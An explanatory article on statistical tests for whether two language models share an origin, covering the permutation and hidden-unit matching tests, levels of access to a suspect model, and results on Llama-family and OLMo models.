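# Testing Whether Two Language Models Are Independent, With and Without Access to Their Weights

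## What does it mean for two language models to be independent?

An independence test for language models is a statistical procedure that compares two models and measures the evidence that they share an origin. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. Language models differ mainly in their weights (also called parameters), the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the output. Two models are independent if each derives from its own random starting weights. They are dependent if one derives from the other or both derive from a common ancestor. The person running the test has a *known model*, whose copies and descendants they want to find, and a *suspect model* that may be one of them.

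Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, set out the problem for a tester who has the weights of both models. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), members of the same Stanford group, take up the harder case where the tester doesn't have the suspect model's weights and must use its answers, or only text it may have written.

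### Where a model's weights come from

Training begins with a random initialization, in which the developer's code draws a starting value for every weight from a simple probability distribution. The code uses a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed. The training program then feeds the model batches of text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one), and shifts all the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Repeating this step many times produces a base model.

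Most people who publish a model skip this stage and start from weights that somebody else has released. Anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model, and the developer cannot take them back (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). A new model made from such weights, by any of several methods, is called a *derivative*.

- Fine-tuning continues the training from the finished weights, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of text.
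- Pruning cuts parts out of the network to make it smaller. The parts may be whole layers, or some of the hidden units within a layer (the interchangeable internal components, each of which corresponds to a row or column in the layer's weight matrices). Meta made its 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 this way, then trained it further.
- Merging combines the weights of several networks into one model without additional training, as Song and Zheng (2026) define it in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*. The simplest merge is a weighted average. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, observe that every mainstream method is linear, or close to it, in each block of weights, so a merged model is roughly a weighted sum of its parents.

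Distillation is a different way to build on an existing model. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and can do this without access to the teacher's weights.

Many models are derived from other models, often over several generations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository. One modest family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1 base model, had 146 derivatives over five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of the platform's downloads to fine-tuned models and another 16% to models with continued pretraining (more of the general training that produced the base model).

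### Null hypotheses and p-values

The null hypothesis, which the evidence may lead the tester to reject, is that the two models are independent. The tester computes a number from the pair, such as a measure of how similar their weight matrices are, and then calculates the p-value, which is the probability that independent models would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The p-value is not the probability that the models are independent, which also depends on how plausible copying was before the test.

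A false positive is a pair of independent models that the tester wrongly declares dependent. If the p-value is exact, the tester can set the false positive rate in advance. Someone who declares dependence whenever the p-value is 0.01 or less will wrongly flag about 1% of independent pairs. That rate may be tolerable in a single dispute, but it is too high for a search. If a tester compares one known model with 1.86 million unrelated ones at that threshold, about 18,600 of them will look like derivatives by chance. At a threshold of one in a hundred million, the expected number of false positives drops to about 0.02. It therefore matters whether a test can produce very small p-values and whether those p-values are reliable.

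A test's power is the probability that it detects dependence when the two models are dependent. Controlling false positives is of little use without power. For example, a program that ignored both models and reported a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 as its p-value would have exactly the intended false positive rate, but it would flag models derived from one another no more often than independent ones.

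### The formal definition

Zhu and colleagues write the weights of the two models as $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and their null hypothesis is

$$H_0: \theta_1 \perp \theta_2,$$

where $\perp$ means that the two are independent random variables: the value of one carries no information about the value of the other. This may seem an odd thing to assert about two files on a disk, whose numbers are fixed. The assertion is about the processes that produced them. Had each developer started over with fresh random numbers, each would have ended up with different weights, and the question is whether the two sets of weights would have varied together.

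Independence only makes sense here if something in the process is random, and Zhu and colleagues allow only the initialization to be. They write a trained model as $\theta = A(\theta^0)$, where $\theta^0$ is the random initialization and $A$ is the learning algorithm. $A$ covers everything else, including the training data, the order of the batches, the design decisions, and even the random choices made during training. They treat $A$ as a fixed function, so all the randomness in $\theta$ comes from $\theta^0$.

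Separate initializations are enough to make two models independent. Suppose the first developer's training turns $\theta_1^0$ into $\theta_1$ by a fixed function $A_1$, the second developer's turns $\theta_2^0$ into $\theta_2$ by a fixed function $A_2$, and the two initializations are independent. Fixed functions of independent random variables are independent, so $\theta_1 \perp \theta_2$. This holds even if $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the same algorithm run on the same data.

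This definition doesn't count shared training data as a link between models, because developers train on heavily overlapping text, much of it from the same public web. If shared data counted, nearly every pair of language models would be dependent, and the test would be useless for finding copies. Holding the data fixed also means that the tester doesn't need to know what the data were, and for a suspect model the tester usually doesn't know. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead take the randomness from the shuffled order of the training examples, so they test a different null hypothesis, that the suspect is independent of the known model's training run.

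The definition sorts the common cases as follows.

| Pair | How the weights arise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A model and its fine-tune | $\theta_2 = A(\theta_1)$ | Dependent |
| Two fine-tunes of one base $\theta_b$ | $\theta_1 = A_1(\theta_b)$, $\theta_2 = A_2(\theta_b)$ | Dependent |
| A model and its pruned version | $\theta_2$ computed from the parts of $\theta_1$ that survive | Dependent |
| Two models trained on the same data from different seeds | $\theta_1 = A(\theta_1^0)$, $\theta_2 = A(\theta_2^0)$ | Independent |
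| A teacher and its distilled student | $\theta_1 = A_1(\theta_1^0)$, $\theta_2 = A_2(\theta_2^0)$, with the teacher's outputs inside $A_2$ | Independent |

Two models fine-tuned from the same base model are dependent, even if their developers had no contact with each other. For example, Vicuna 1.5, a chat model, and CodeLlama, a programming model, are dependent because both descend from Llama 2. A merged model is also dependent on each of its parents.

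Two models trained on the same data from different seeds may well behave alike, and people would ordinarily call them related, but they are independent under this definition because no weights passed between them. Zhu and colleagues trained such a pair to check their tests for false alarms. Both models used the 7-billion-parameter architecture of OLMo, an openly documented model family, and were trained on one dataset with separately chosen initializations and data orders. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides a larger public collection of such models, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes.

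Distillation complicates this definition because the student's weights depend on the teacher's through the text the teacher writes. A teacher trained from another seed would have written somewhat different text, so under a literal reading of $\theta_1 \perp \theta_2$ the two models should count as dependent. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by treating the teacher's text like any other training data, as part of $A_2$, which is fixed. This does little harm to their exact tests, which look for a shared arrangement of hidden units. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its outputs, so a student that sees only the teacher's text can't learn their arrangement. But treating the text as fixed narrows the question to whether one model inherited weights from the other, and leaves aside whether one learned from the other.

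That narrowing matters in current disputes over distillation. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It describes distillation as a legitimate research technique, but accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and others of using it to extract billions of tokens from American models in breach of their terms of use. Even if every accusation is correct, a model trained from a fresh initialization on text from Claude or GPT would still be independent of both under this definition.

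You can't tell from the word "distilled" in a model's name whether it is independent of its teacher. The reference pool of *TokenPrint* (2026), a method for tracing where models come from, includes five distillations of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen and Llama bases. Each is independent of its teacher, R1, but dependent on the base whose weights it started from. But Zhu and colleagues list distilgpt2, a small distilled version of OpenAI's GPT-2, as *not* independent of GPT-2, probably because its makers started it from some of GPT-2's layers, which makes it a pruned model as well as a distilled one.

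### Who wants such a test

Developers want to test for independence so that they can enforce licences. Freely available weights often come with conditions, such as Meta's requirement that products using its Llama 3 models display the words "Built with Meta Llama 3". Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to drift from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive ones over successive generations of derived models, sometimes departing from the upstream model's terms. Public records of which models derive from which are unreliable. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a base model but neither requires nor checks this information, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, more than 60% of the models there document no parentage.

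Auditors care about a model's origin for a different reason, which is that it bears on the model's risks and on who is answerable for them. Zhu and colleagues give liability as a motive alongside intellectual property. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that companies can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. It added that tracing such derivatives is far harder than locating equipment. The report is directed at Chinese models in particular, but the tracing problem is the same for any open-weight model.

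One of the companies it examined, Anysphere, had already released a dependent model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by Moonshot AI. The company confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a deeplearning.ai article, describes how the company took Kimi's weights, continued pretraining on a large body of code and then applied reinforcement learning (training by reward). Composer 2 is therefore a fine-tune and dependent on Kimi, even though an executive said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training.

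### Four levels of access

Customers use Cursor's follow-up model, Composer 2.5, through Cursor's own editor, so they can read its answers but cannot inspect its weights. Studies of model provenance usually assume that the tester has less access to the suspect model than to the known one. In *Stemma* (2026), for instance, the tester can read the known model's next-token scores but only the suspect's written responses.

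Terms for the levels of access vary. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) calls access to a suspect model's output probabilities black-box, whereas *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) calls it grey-box and keeps "black-box" for more restrictive interfaces. The second usage is more helpful here because probabilities carry much more information than text. *EverTracer* (2025), a fingerprinting method that needs these probabilities, describes the requirement as consistent with many commercial and research interfaces. At the strict end, *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) assumes that the tester sees only the final text and does not even know the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model.

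At the next level down, the tester has only text they did not ask for, such as the post history of a social media account that may be a bot. Kuditipudi and colleagues call this the observational setting. Each level of access includes the ones below it, since anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities, and anyone who can send prompts can collect text.

| Access to the suspect model | What the tester sees | What stays hidden |
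|---|---|---|
| Weights (white-box) | Every parameter, the architecture, and the internal activations on any input | Often the training data and the model's history |
| Output probabilities (grey-box) | The probability of each token, as well as the text | Weights and internal activations |
| Generated text on request (black-box) | Answers to prompts of the tester's choosing | Also the probabilities, and usually the system prompt and sampling settings |
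| Text found in the wild (observational) | Text that somebody else produced | Also the prompts, and possibly whether a model wrote the text at all |

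## How can comparing weights produce an exact p-value?

A tester who has both sets of weights can measure their similarity in many ways, for instance by the distance between corresponding matrices. It is harder to know how similar independent models should be. Two networks with the same architecture and similar training text may resemble each other somewhat without any copying, and nobody can say in advance how much. Retraining the known model from thousands of fresh initializations would show how often a new version came as close to the suspect as the original does, but this is too expensive for a large language model.

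Zhu and colleagues create their alternative versions with very little computation, by shuffling interchangeable parts of the network. Random initialization determines the order of these parts in the weight file, so the developer's training could just as easily have produced the shuffled weights. A shuffled copy can therefore stand in for a retrained one. This works only under certain assumptions about architecture and training, and Zhu and colleagues call the case where those assumptions hold the *constrained setting*.

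### Why hidden units have no natural order

A Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the vector for each token separately. The interchangeable parts are the hidden units of the MLPs. Llama and many other models use a gated MLP, which takes a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and computes

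$$f(x) = D\big(\sigma(Gx) \odot (Ux)\big).$$

Here $G$ (the gate projection) and $U$ (the up projection) are matrices with $h$ rows and $d$ columns, and $D$ (the down projection) has $d$ rows and $h$ columns. The function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each of the $h$ hidden units has one row of $G$, one row of $U$ and one column of $D$, so the formula is a sum over units:

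$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{h} D_{:,k}\,\sigma(G_k \cdot x)\,(U_k \cdot x).$$

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. If someone moves unit 5 to position 900, and moves its two rows and its column together, the layer computes exactly what it did before. In matrix notation, let $\pi$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the rows of whatever it multiplies. The reordered layer has weights $\pi G$, $\pi U$ and $D\pi^T$. Since $\sigma$ and $\odot$ work entry by entry, the reordering passes through them, and $\pi^T\pi$ is the identity:

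$$D\pi^T\big(\sigma(\pi Gx) \odot (\pi Ux)\big) = D\pi^T\pi\big(\sigma(Gx) \odot (Ux)\big) = f(x).$$

*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves in its appendix that ordinary, ungated networks have the same symmetry, with $n!$ equivalent orderings for a layer of $n$ units. An MLP in Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has more than 53,000 digits.

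This symmetry usually makes weights harder to compare. Networks trained from different seeds have their units in unrelated orders, so *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026), for example, lines up the units before comparing weights across seeds. An independence test uses this order as evidence. Fine-tuning changes each unit's weights slightly but leaves the unit in place, so a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order. Two independently trained models are very unlikely to have matching orders by chance.

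### What the tester must assume about the known model

Let $\Pi$ be the set of all reorderings of the known model's hidden units. If the model's initialization and training both treat the hidden units alike, a reordered copy of the model is as likely as the original.

The initialization must be *invariant*, meaning that $\theta^0$ and $\pi(\theta^0)$ have the same probability distribution for every $\pi$ in $\Pi$. Standard schemes meet this condition because they draw all entries of a matrix independently from one distribution, which makes every order of the rows equally likely. A scheme that gave later units larger starting weights would violate this condition.

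For training, the condition is *equivariance*:

$$\pi(A(\theta^0)) = A(\pi(\theta^0)).$$

Shuffling the units after training gives the same model as shuffling them first and then training on the same batches in the same order.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method, satisfies this condition. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$, meaning the direction in which the prediction error grows fastest, and moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ the other way. Reordering the units leaves the outputs unchanged, so it leaves the loss unchanged too, and the entries of the gradient simply move along with their units: $\nabla \mathcal{L}(\pi(\theta)) = \pi(\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta))$. One step from the shuffled weights therefore gives

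$$\pi(\theta) - \eta\,\pi(\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)) = \pi\big(\theta - \eta\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)\big),$$

which is the shuffled version of one step from the original weights. The same holds for the next step, and so on to the end of training.

Adam, a more elaborate and widely used method, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the step size. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), a theoretical paper on networks that learn modular addition, includes a proof for Adam in a related setting, and the reasoning carries over. Because Adam squares each gradient entry separately, squaring and then reordering the entries gives the same result as reordering and then squaring. The running averages start out symmetric and each update keeps them so, by induction. Weight decay (a steady shrinking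 of all weights) also preserves the symmetry, because it is linear and treats every weight alike.

Adam has less symmetry than plain gradient descent. According to *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024), it is equivariant to permutations but not to rotations, because a rotation mixes coordinates that Adam scales separately. Training with Adam is therefore not, in general, equally likely to produce a model and a rotated copy of it, so the tester has to use only permutations.

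Zhu and colleagues give an example of a method that breaks equivariance by making a unit's learning rate depend on its position. Suppose two units have one weight each, starting at 1 and 5, and the gradient is 1 for both. The learning rate is 0.1 in the first position and 0.2 in the second. One step gives (0.9, 4.8), and swapping the units afterwards gives (4.8, 0.9). Swapping first and then taking the step gives (4.9, 0.8). The final weights depend on the position in which each unit was trained, so a shuffled copy is no longer as plausible as the original.

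Dropout, which switches off a random selection of hidden units at each training step, causes the same difficulty in a less contrived way. Zhu and colleagues treat everything except the initialization as fixed, including the list of units to switch off. An instruction such as "switch off unit 3 at step 1" identifies a unit by its position, so training with a fixed list is almost never equivariant. They solve this by letting the training algorithm be random and requiring equivariance only in distribution, which means that shuffling the trained model must give the same *distribution* of models as training from shuffled starting weights. Dropout meets this weaker condition because it is equally likely to switch off any unit, and the proof of validity still holds. The dropout choices are then part of the randomness, so the suspect must be independent of them as well as of the initialization. This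 seldom matters in practice because developers of language models have largely stopped using dropout.

### The permutation test

Zhu and colleagues call their general procedure PERMTEST. The tester chooses a number of copies $T$ and a similarity score $\phi$ that is higher for more similar models. The procedure then has five steps.

1. Compute the score of the original pair, $\phi_0 = \phi(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, where $\theta_1$ is the known model and $\theta_2$ the suspect.
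2. Draw $T$ reorderings $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ at random, with every reordering equally likely, and apply each to the known model. Leave the suspect alone.
3. Compute the score of each copy, $\phi_t = \phi(\pi_t(\theta_1), \theta_2)$.
4. Count the copies that score higher than the original. If some copies tie with it, add a random whole number $\xi$ between zero and the number of ties.
5. Report

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : \phi_t > \phi_0\} + \xi}{T+1}.$$

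If 2 of 99 copies score higher than the original and none tie, the p-value is 3/100. (The last line of the published pseudocode returns one minus a similar fraction, which could come out as zero. The theorem and the reported results agree with the formula above.)

If the models are independent, $\hat p$ is equally likely to take each of the values $1/(T+1), 2/(T+1), \dots, 1$. The proof begins by combining the two assumptions. Writing $\overset{d}{=}$ for "has the same distribution as",

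$$\pi(\theta_1) = \pi(A(\theta_1^0)) = A(\pi(\theta_1^0)) \overset{d}{=} A(\theta_1^0) = \theta_1.$$

The second equality follows from equivariance, and the next step follows from invariance. So a reordered known model has the same distribution as the original. Under the null hypothesis, the suspect $\theta_2$ is independent of $\theta_1$, so $(\pi(\theta_1), \theta_2)$ also has the same distribution as $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$.

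It remains to show that the original and its $T$ copies are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arise in any order. Imagine that somebody had applied one more random reordering, $\pi_0$, to the known model before the test began. By the previous step, this changes none of the probabilities. The versions under comparison are now

$$\pi_0(\theta_1),\quad \pi_1\pi_0(\theta_1),\quad \dots,\quad \pi_T\pi_0(\theta_1).$$

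Reshuffling a shuffled deck of cards gives a random order unrelated to the previous one. In the same way, $\pi_0, \pi_1\pi_0, \dots, \pi_T\pi_0$ are independent, uniformly random reorderings. All $T+1$ versions are therefore random draws from the possible orderings of one network, and nothing distinguishes the original from the others. With ties broken at random, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to $T+1$, and $\hat p$ is this rank divided by $T+1$.

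The shuffling step works because reorderings form a mathematical group, meaning that leaving the order unchanged counts as a reordering, every reordering can be undone by another, and applying two in succession gives another reordering. Zhu and colleagues state their theorem for any finite set of transformations, which is slightly too general. Hemerik and Goeman (2014), in *Exact testing with random permutations*, emphasise that without a group structure such tests can produce far too many or far too few false positives.

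The theorem can fail when the permitted transformations don't form a group. Suppose a network has three units, and the only permitted transformation moves every unit one place along, with the last going to the front. Repeating it gives a cycle of three versions, each equally likely to be the original. Suppose they score 3, 2 and 1, in that order. A test with $T=1$ compares the original with the next version in the cycle. The original scores higher in two cases out of three, so the test returns a p-value of 1/2 two thirds of the time, when it should do so half the time. Zhu and colleagues' tests aren't affected because they use the full set of reorderings, which is a group.

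### How small the p-value can be

The smallest p-value PERMTEST can return is $1/(T+1)$, even if the suspect is an exact duplicate of the known model. Zhu and colleagues used $T = 99$, which gives a minimum of 0.01.

The 1 in the formula keeps the p-value above zero when no copy beats the original. With 99 copies, the original ranks first by luck in 1% of independent pairs, but dropping the 1 would give a p-value of zero, which passes any threshold. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) takes its title from this mistake. Hemerik and Goeman warn that the error is worst at very small thresholds, which a large search needs.

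Using more copies would lower the smallest possible p-value, but each copy needs a new score. Zhu and colleagues used PERMTEST with a score equal to minus the sum of the Euclidean distances between corresponding layers of the two models. Each score is computed from billions of weights, and reaching a p-value of one in a hundred million would require repeating that computation almost 100 million times.

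For that test they shuffled the embedding dimension as well as the hidden units. The embedding dimension is the set of positions within the vector that passes from block to block. Every block reads from this vector and writes to it, so the same reordering has to apply to the embedding table, the attention matrices, the normalisation weights and all the MLPs. Each MLP's hidden units can be reordered separately because they are used only within that MLP.

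The proof holds for any score $\phi$. A poor choice reduces the test's power but cannot increase the false positive rate. At the extreme, a score that depends only on the models' outputs is the same for every copy, so the p-value is determined entirely by random tie-breaking.

### Whose word the tester has to take

The proof makes assumptions only about the known model, $\theta_1$, because PERMTEST shuffles only that model's weights. The suspect can have any weights, provided they are independent of the known model's. The false positive rate stays the same even if the suspect's developer used an unusual optimizer, published false training records or set the weights by hand. A developer who tests other people's models against its own therefore only needs to know how it trained its own model. An outside auditor or a court would still have to accept or check the developer's account of that training.

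This protects only against false positives. A dishonest developer could fine-tune the known model and then shuffle its hidden units, which destroys the shared order without changing any output. PERMTEST would then be unlikely to return a low p-value, even though the models are dependent.

### A faster route through matching

To get p-values far below 0.01 without millions of copies, Zhu and colleagues designed scores whose distribution under the null hypothesis is the same for every pair of models. The tester can work out this distribution in advance instead of simulating it.

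The calculation begins with a matrix for each model that has one row per hidden unit. This can be the up projection $U$, where each row holds some of a unit's weights, or a matrix of activations. For the activation matrix, the tester runs the same token sequences through both models, and each row records one unit's activations at every position. Zhu and colleagues drew these tokens at random from the models' vocabulary, though any input would keep the test valid. Their public code, *LLM Model Tracing* (Ahmed), has a separate option for each version.

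The tester then computes the cosine similarity between every row of the first matrix and every row of the second, which gives an $h \times h$ table $C$. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two rows, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The next step is to pair off the units. Pairing each with its most similar counterpart could assign two units to the same partner, so the tester looks for the one-to-one matching $m$ with the highest total similarity:

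$$m = \arg\max_{m} \sum_{i=1}^{h} C_{i,\,m(i)}.$$

This is the linear assignment problem, which efficient algorithms can solve exactly. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) used the same idea earlier to line up the units of separately trained networks so that their weights could be merged. Matching all the layers at once is much harder (NP-hard for networks of more than two layers), but it reduces to linear assignment if one layer varies while the others stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues avoid the harder problem by matching each MLP separately.

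Someone who wants to merge two networks uses the matching to put the units of one into the order of the other. Zhu and colleagues instead use it to check whether the units were already in the same order. If the suspect is a fine-tune of the known model, unit 1 should match unit 1, unit 2 should match unit 2, and so on, so $m$ should be close to the identity. If the models are independent, $m$ is equally likely to be any of the $h!$ permutations, whatever the two models learned. As in PERMTEST, this is because every shuffle of the known model's units was equally likely, and shuffling those units shuffles the matching in the same way.

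To measure how close $m$ is to the identity, Zhu and colleagues use Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h}(m(i) - i)^2}{h(h^2-1)},$$

which equals 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for a random one. They convert it to a p-value through

$$t = \rho\sqrt{\frac{h-2}{1-\rho^2}}, \qquad \hat p = P(T_{h-2} > t),$$

where $T_{h-2}$ follows Student's t-distribution with $h-2$ degrees of freedom.

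This measure is very sensitive in large layers. With 14,336 hidden units, the correlation of a random matching has a standard deviation of about 0.008. If fine-tuning changed the model so much that only one unit in twenty still matched itself and the rest were paired at random, $\rho$ would be around 0.05. Even in a single layer, that corresponds to $t \approx 6$ and a p-value of about one in a billion.

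### How exact is the conversion?

The matching is exactly uniform under the null hypothesis, but the t-distribution only approximates the distribution of $\rho$. The t-distribution is continuous and unbounded, while $\rho$ takes finitely many values, none above 1. A layer small enough to count by hand shows how large the resulting error can be.

Take ten hidden units, and suppose that the matching pairs each with its own counterpart, except that it swaps two neighbours. Both of these are off by one place, so the sum of squared differences is 2, and

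$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{10 \times 99} = \frac{163}{165} \approx 0.988, \qquad t = \frac{163}{\sqrt{82}} \approx 18.0.$$

With 8 degrees of freedom, the t-distribution gives a p-value of about $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$.

Counting the possible matchings gives the exact p-value. Of the $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ matchings, only the identity has a higher correlation than the observed one, and nine have the same correlation, since there are nine pairs of neighbours to swap. The probability of a result at least this extreme is therefore $10/10! \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-6}$, about 59 times the figure from the t-distribution. The t-distribution's figure is even smaller than the probability of a *perfect* match, $1/10! \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-7}$.

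| Matching of ten units | $\rho$ | p-value from the t-distribution | p-value from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| One swap of neighbours | 0.988 | $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Two separate swaps of neighbours | 0.976 | $7.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |

The error shrinks away from the extreme, from a factor of 59 with one swap to 14 with two.

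PERMTEST can use $\rho$ as its score and has no such error. With 99 copies of the one-swap layer, it would almost certainly return 0.01, because a random reordering has less than a three-in-a-million chance of scoring as high as the original. This is much weaker evidence than a p-value of $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$, but independent models are guaranteed to get 0.01 with a probability of exactly one in a hundred. With an enormous number of copies, the result would settle between $2.8 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2.8 \times 10^{-6}$, depending on how ties were broken, and would always stay above the t-distribution's figure.

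Real layers have thousands of units, so the approximation is good at any ordinary threshold, but the exponent is unreliable in the far tail. For a perfect match between two layers of 14,336 units, the conversion gives a p-value of zero, while the true probability is about $10^{-53{,}363}$. This difference doesn't matter when deciding whether a model is a copy. Zhu and colleagues call these p-values exact, which is strictly true of PERMTEST and of the random matching, but only approximately true of the converted p-value.

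### Combining the layers

A model with 32 blocks has 32 MLPs and so gives 32 p-values. Zhu and colleagues merge them by Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms:

$$X = -2\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ln \hat p^{(\ell)}.$$

If the p-values are independent and each is uniform between 0 and 1, $X$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2L$ degrees of freedom. The combined p-value is then the probability that such a variable is at least as large as the observed $X$. Weak evidence from many layers adds up quickly. If each of 32 layers gave a p-value of 0.1, the combined p-value would be about $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$.

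This gain depends on the p-values being independent. If the 32 layers always gave the same p-value, all 32 p-values would be 0.1 or less for one in ten pairs of independent models, and combining them with Fisher's method would make each of those pairs look like proof of copying.

Under the assumptions about initialization and training, the matchings from different layers are independent of each other, even though the same training run shaped all the layers and their weights are dependent. The matchings depend on the *order* of the units in each MLP. Shuffling the units of block 3 doesn't change its output, so block 7 receives the same inputs and its matching stays the same. Under the same assumptions, every combination of an order for block 3 and an order for block 7 was equally likely. The pair of matchings is therefore uniform over all possible pairs, which makes the two matchings independent.

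The argument applies only to parts of the network that can be shuffled separately. The weight-based and activation-based p-values for one MLP reflect the same order of the same units, so a tester can't treat them as independent evidence. The attention matrices are similarly linked because the embedding dimension runs through every block. When Zhu and colleagues compared individual matrices of this kind in two models with different architectures, they reported each p-value separately rather than combining them.

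## What have the tests found on real models?

The proofs show that the tests control false positives under assumptions about training, but not how often the tests detect real derivatives. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on 21 public models that share the Llama-7B architecture, which has 32 MLPs. They checked the results against published documentation of which models share a base.

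Twenty-one models make 210 pairs, of which 69 are dependent and 141 are independent. The dependent pairs have little variety, because 66 of the 69 are pairs among the 12 models in the Llama 2 family (12 × 11 / 2 = 66).

### Llama 2 and its relatives

Zhu and colleagues computed three p-values for each pair, one from PERMTEST with the distance score and two from matching hidden units, by their up-projection weights or by their activations. These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

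| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Relationship | Distance (PERMTEST) | Matched weights | Matched activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (the first Llama) | Independent | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | Independent | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | Independent | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Dependent | 0.01 | ε | ε |
| CodeLlama | Dependent | 0.01 | ε | ε |
| Llemma | Dependent | 0.01 | ε | ε |

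Here ε is 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that standard 64-bit arithmetic can hold at full precision. A p-value of ε means only that the computed value was too small to represent.

All 69 dependent pairs followed the pattern of the last three rows. For the 141 independent pairs, each test's p-values were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the test's assumptions about training hold. This check is useful because outsiders usually can't verify those assumptions themselves. It is weaker than 141 separate trials would be, since each model appears in 20 pairs.

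The distance test gave every derivative a p-value of 0.01, the lowest it can produce. One or two of the 141 independent pairs would be expected to get the same value by chance, and a tester who saw only the p-value couldn't tell them from fine-tunes. The matching tests don't have this problem, because their p-values for derivatives are hundreds of orders of magnitude below any that chance would produce among 141 pairs.

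The first row of the table compares Llama and Llama 2. Meta trained both models and gave them the same architecture at this size, but none of the three tests found any sign of dependence.

Llemma, a model for mathematics, is the hardest case among these derivatives because it is two generations away from Llama 2. Its developers started from CodeLlama, a fine-tune of Llama 2. Together, the two stages added 750 billion tokens of training, or 37.5% of the amount used to train Llama 2. The hidden units still matched well enough that both p-values were as small as the arithmetic could represent.

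That result doesn't show how much more training a model could undergo before the signal disappeared. Vicuna 1.5, a much lighter fine-tune, has the same p-value as Llemma, so the p-values can't rank derivatives by how much they have changed from their parent.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the weight-matching test on four models with 70 billion parameters. One was Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral. Its p-value against Llama 2 70B was ε, which they took as confirmation that Miqu derives from Llama 2. The other two comparisons with Llama 2 70B gave no significant evidence of dependence, with p-values of 0.571 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 0.539 for Palmyra-Fin.

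### Two models with the same recipe

To check whether a shared training recipe could make a test falsely indicate copying, Zhu and colleagues compared their two OLMo models at four points in training. They had trained both models on the same dataset, Dolma, but from different seeds.

| Training tokens | Matched weights | Matched activations | Distance (PERMTEST) | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
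| 100 million | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.07 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.06 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.93 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.64 | 0.027 |

The last column shows the results of a fourth test, which Zhu and colleagues designed for models that someone has rearranged. This test has no proof behind it, so it needs this control more than the others do. Its result at 18 billion tokens, 0.027, is below the common significance threshold of 0.05. But it is the lowest of 16 numbers, and the lowest of 16 independent, uniformly random p-values would be that low about 35% of the time.

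The control is small. The four rows come from one pair of training runs, and 18 billion tokens is less than 1% of what Llama 2 was trained on. If two models with the same recipe slowly became more alike in a way the robust test detects, this experiment might have stopped too early to show it. The exact tests don't depend on this control, because their proof covers training of any length.

### Why a raw distance misleads

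In the 21-model experiment, PERMTEST gave every dependent pair the lowest possible p-value when it used the Euclidean distance between the models' weights. Xu and colleagues (2024) had concluded that this kind of distance is not a reliable sign of dependence. According to Zhu and colleagues, the earlier study found that some dependent pairs were further apart than some independent ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because PERMTEST in effect standardizes the distances.

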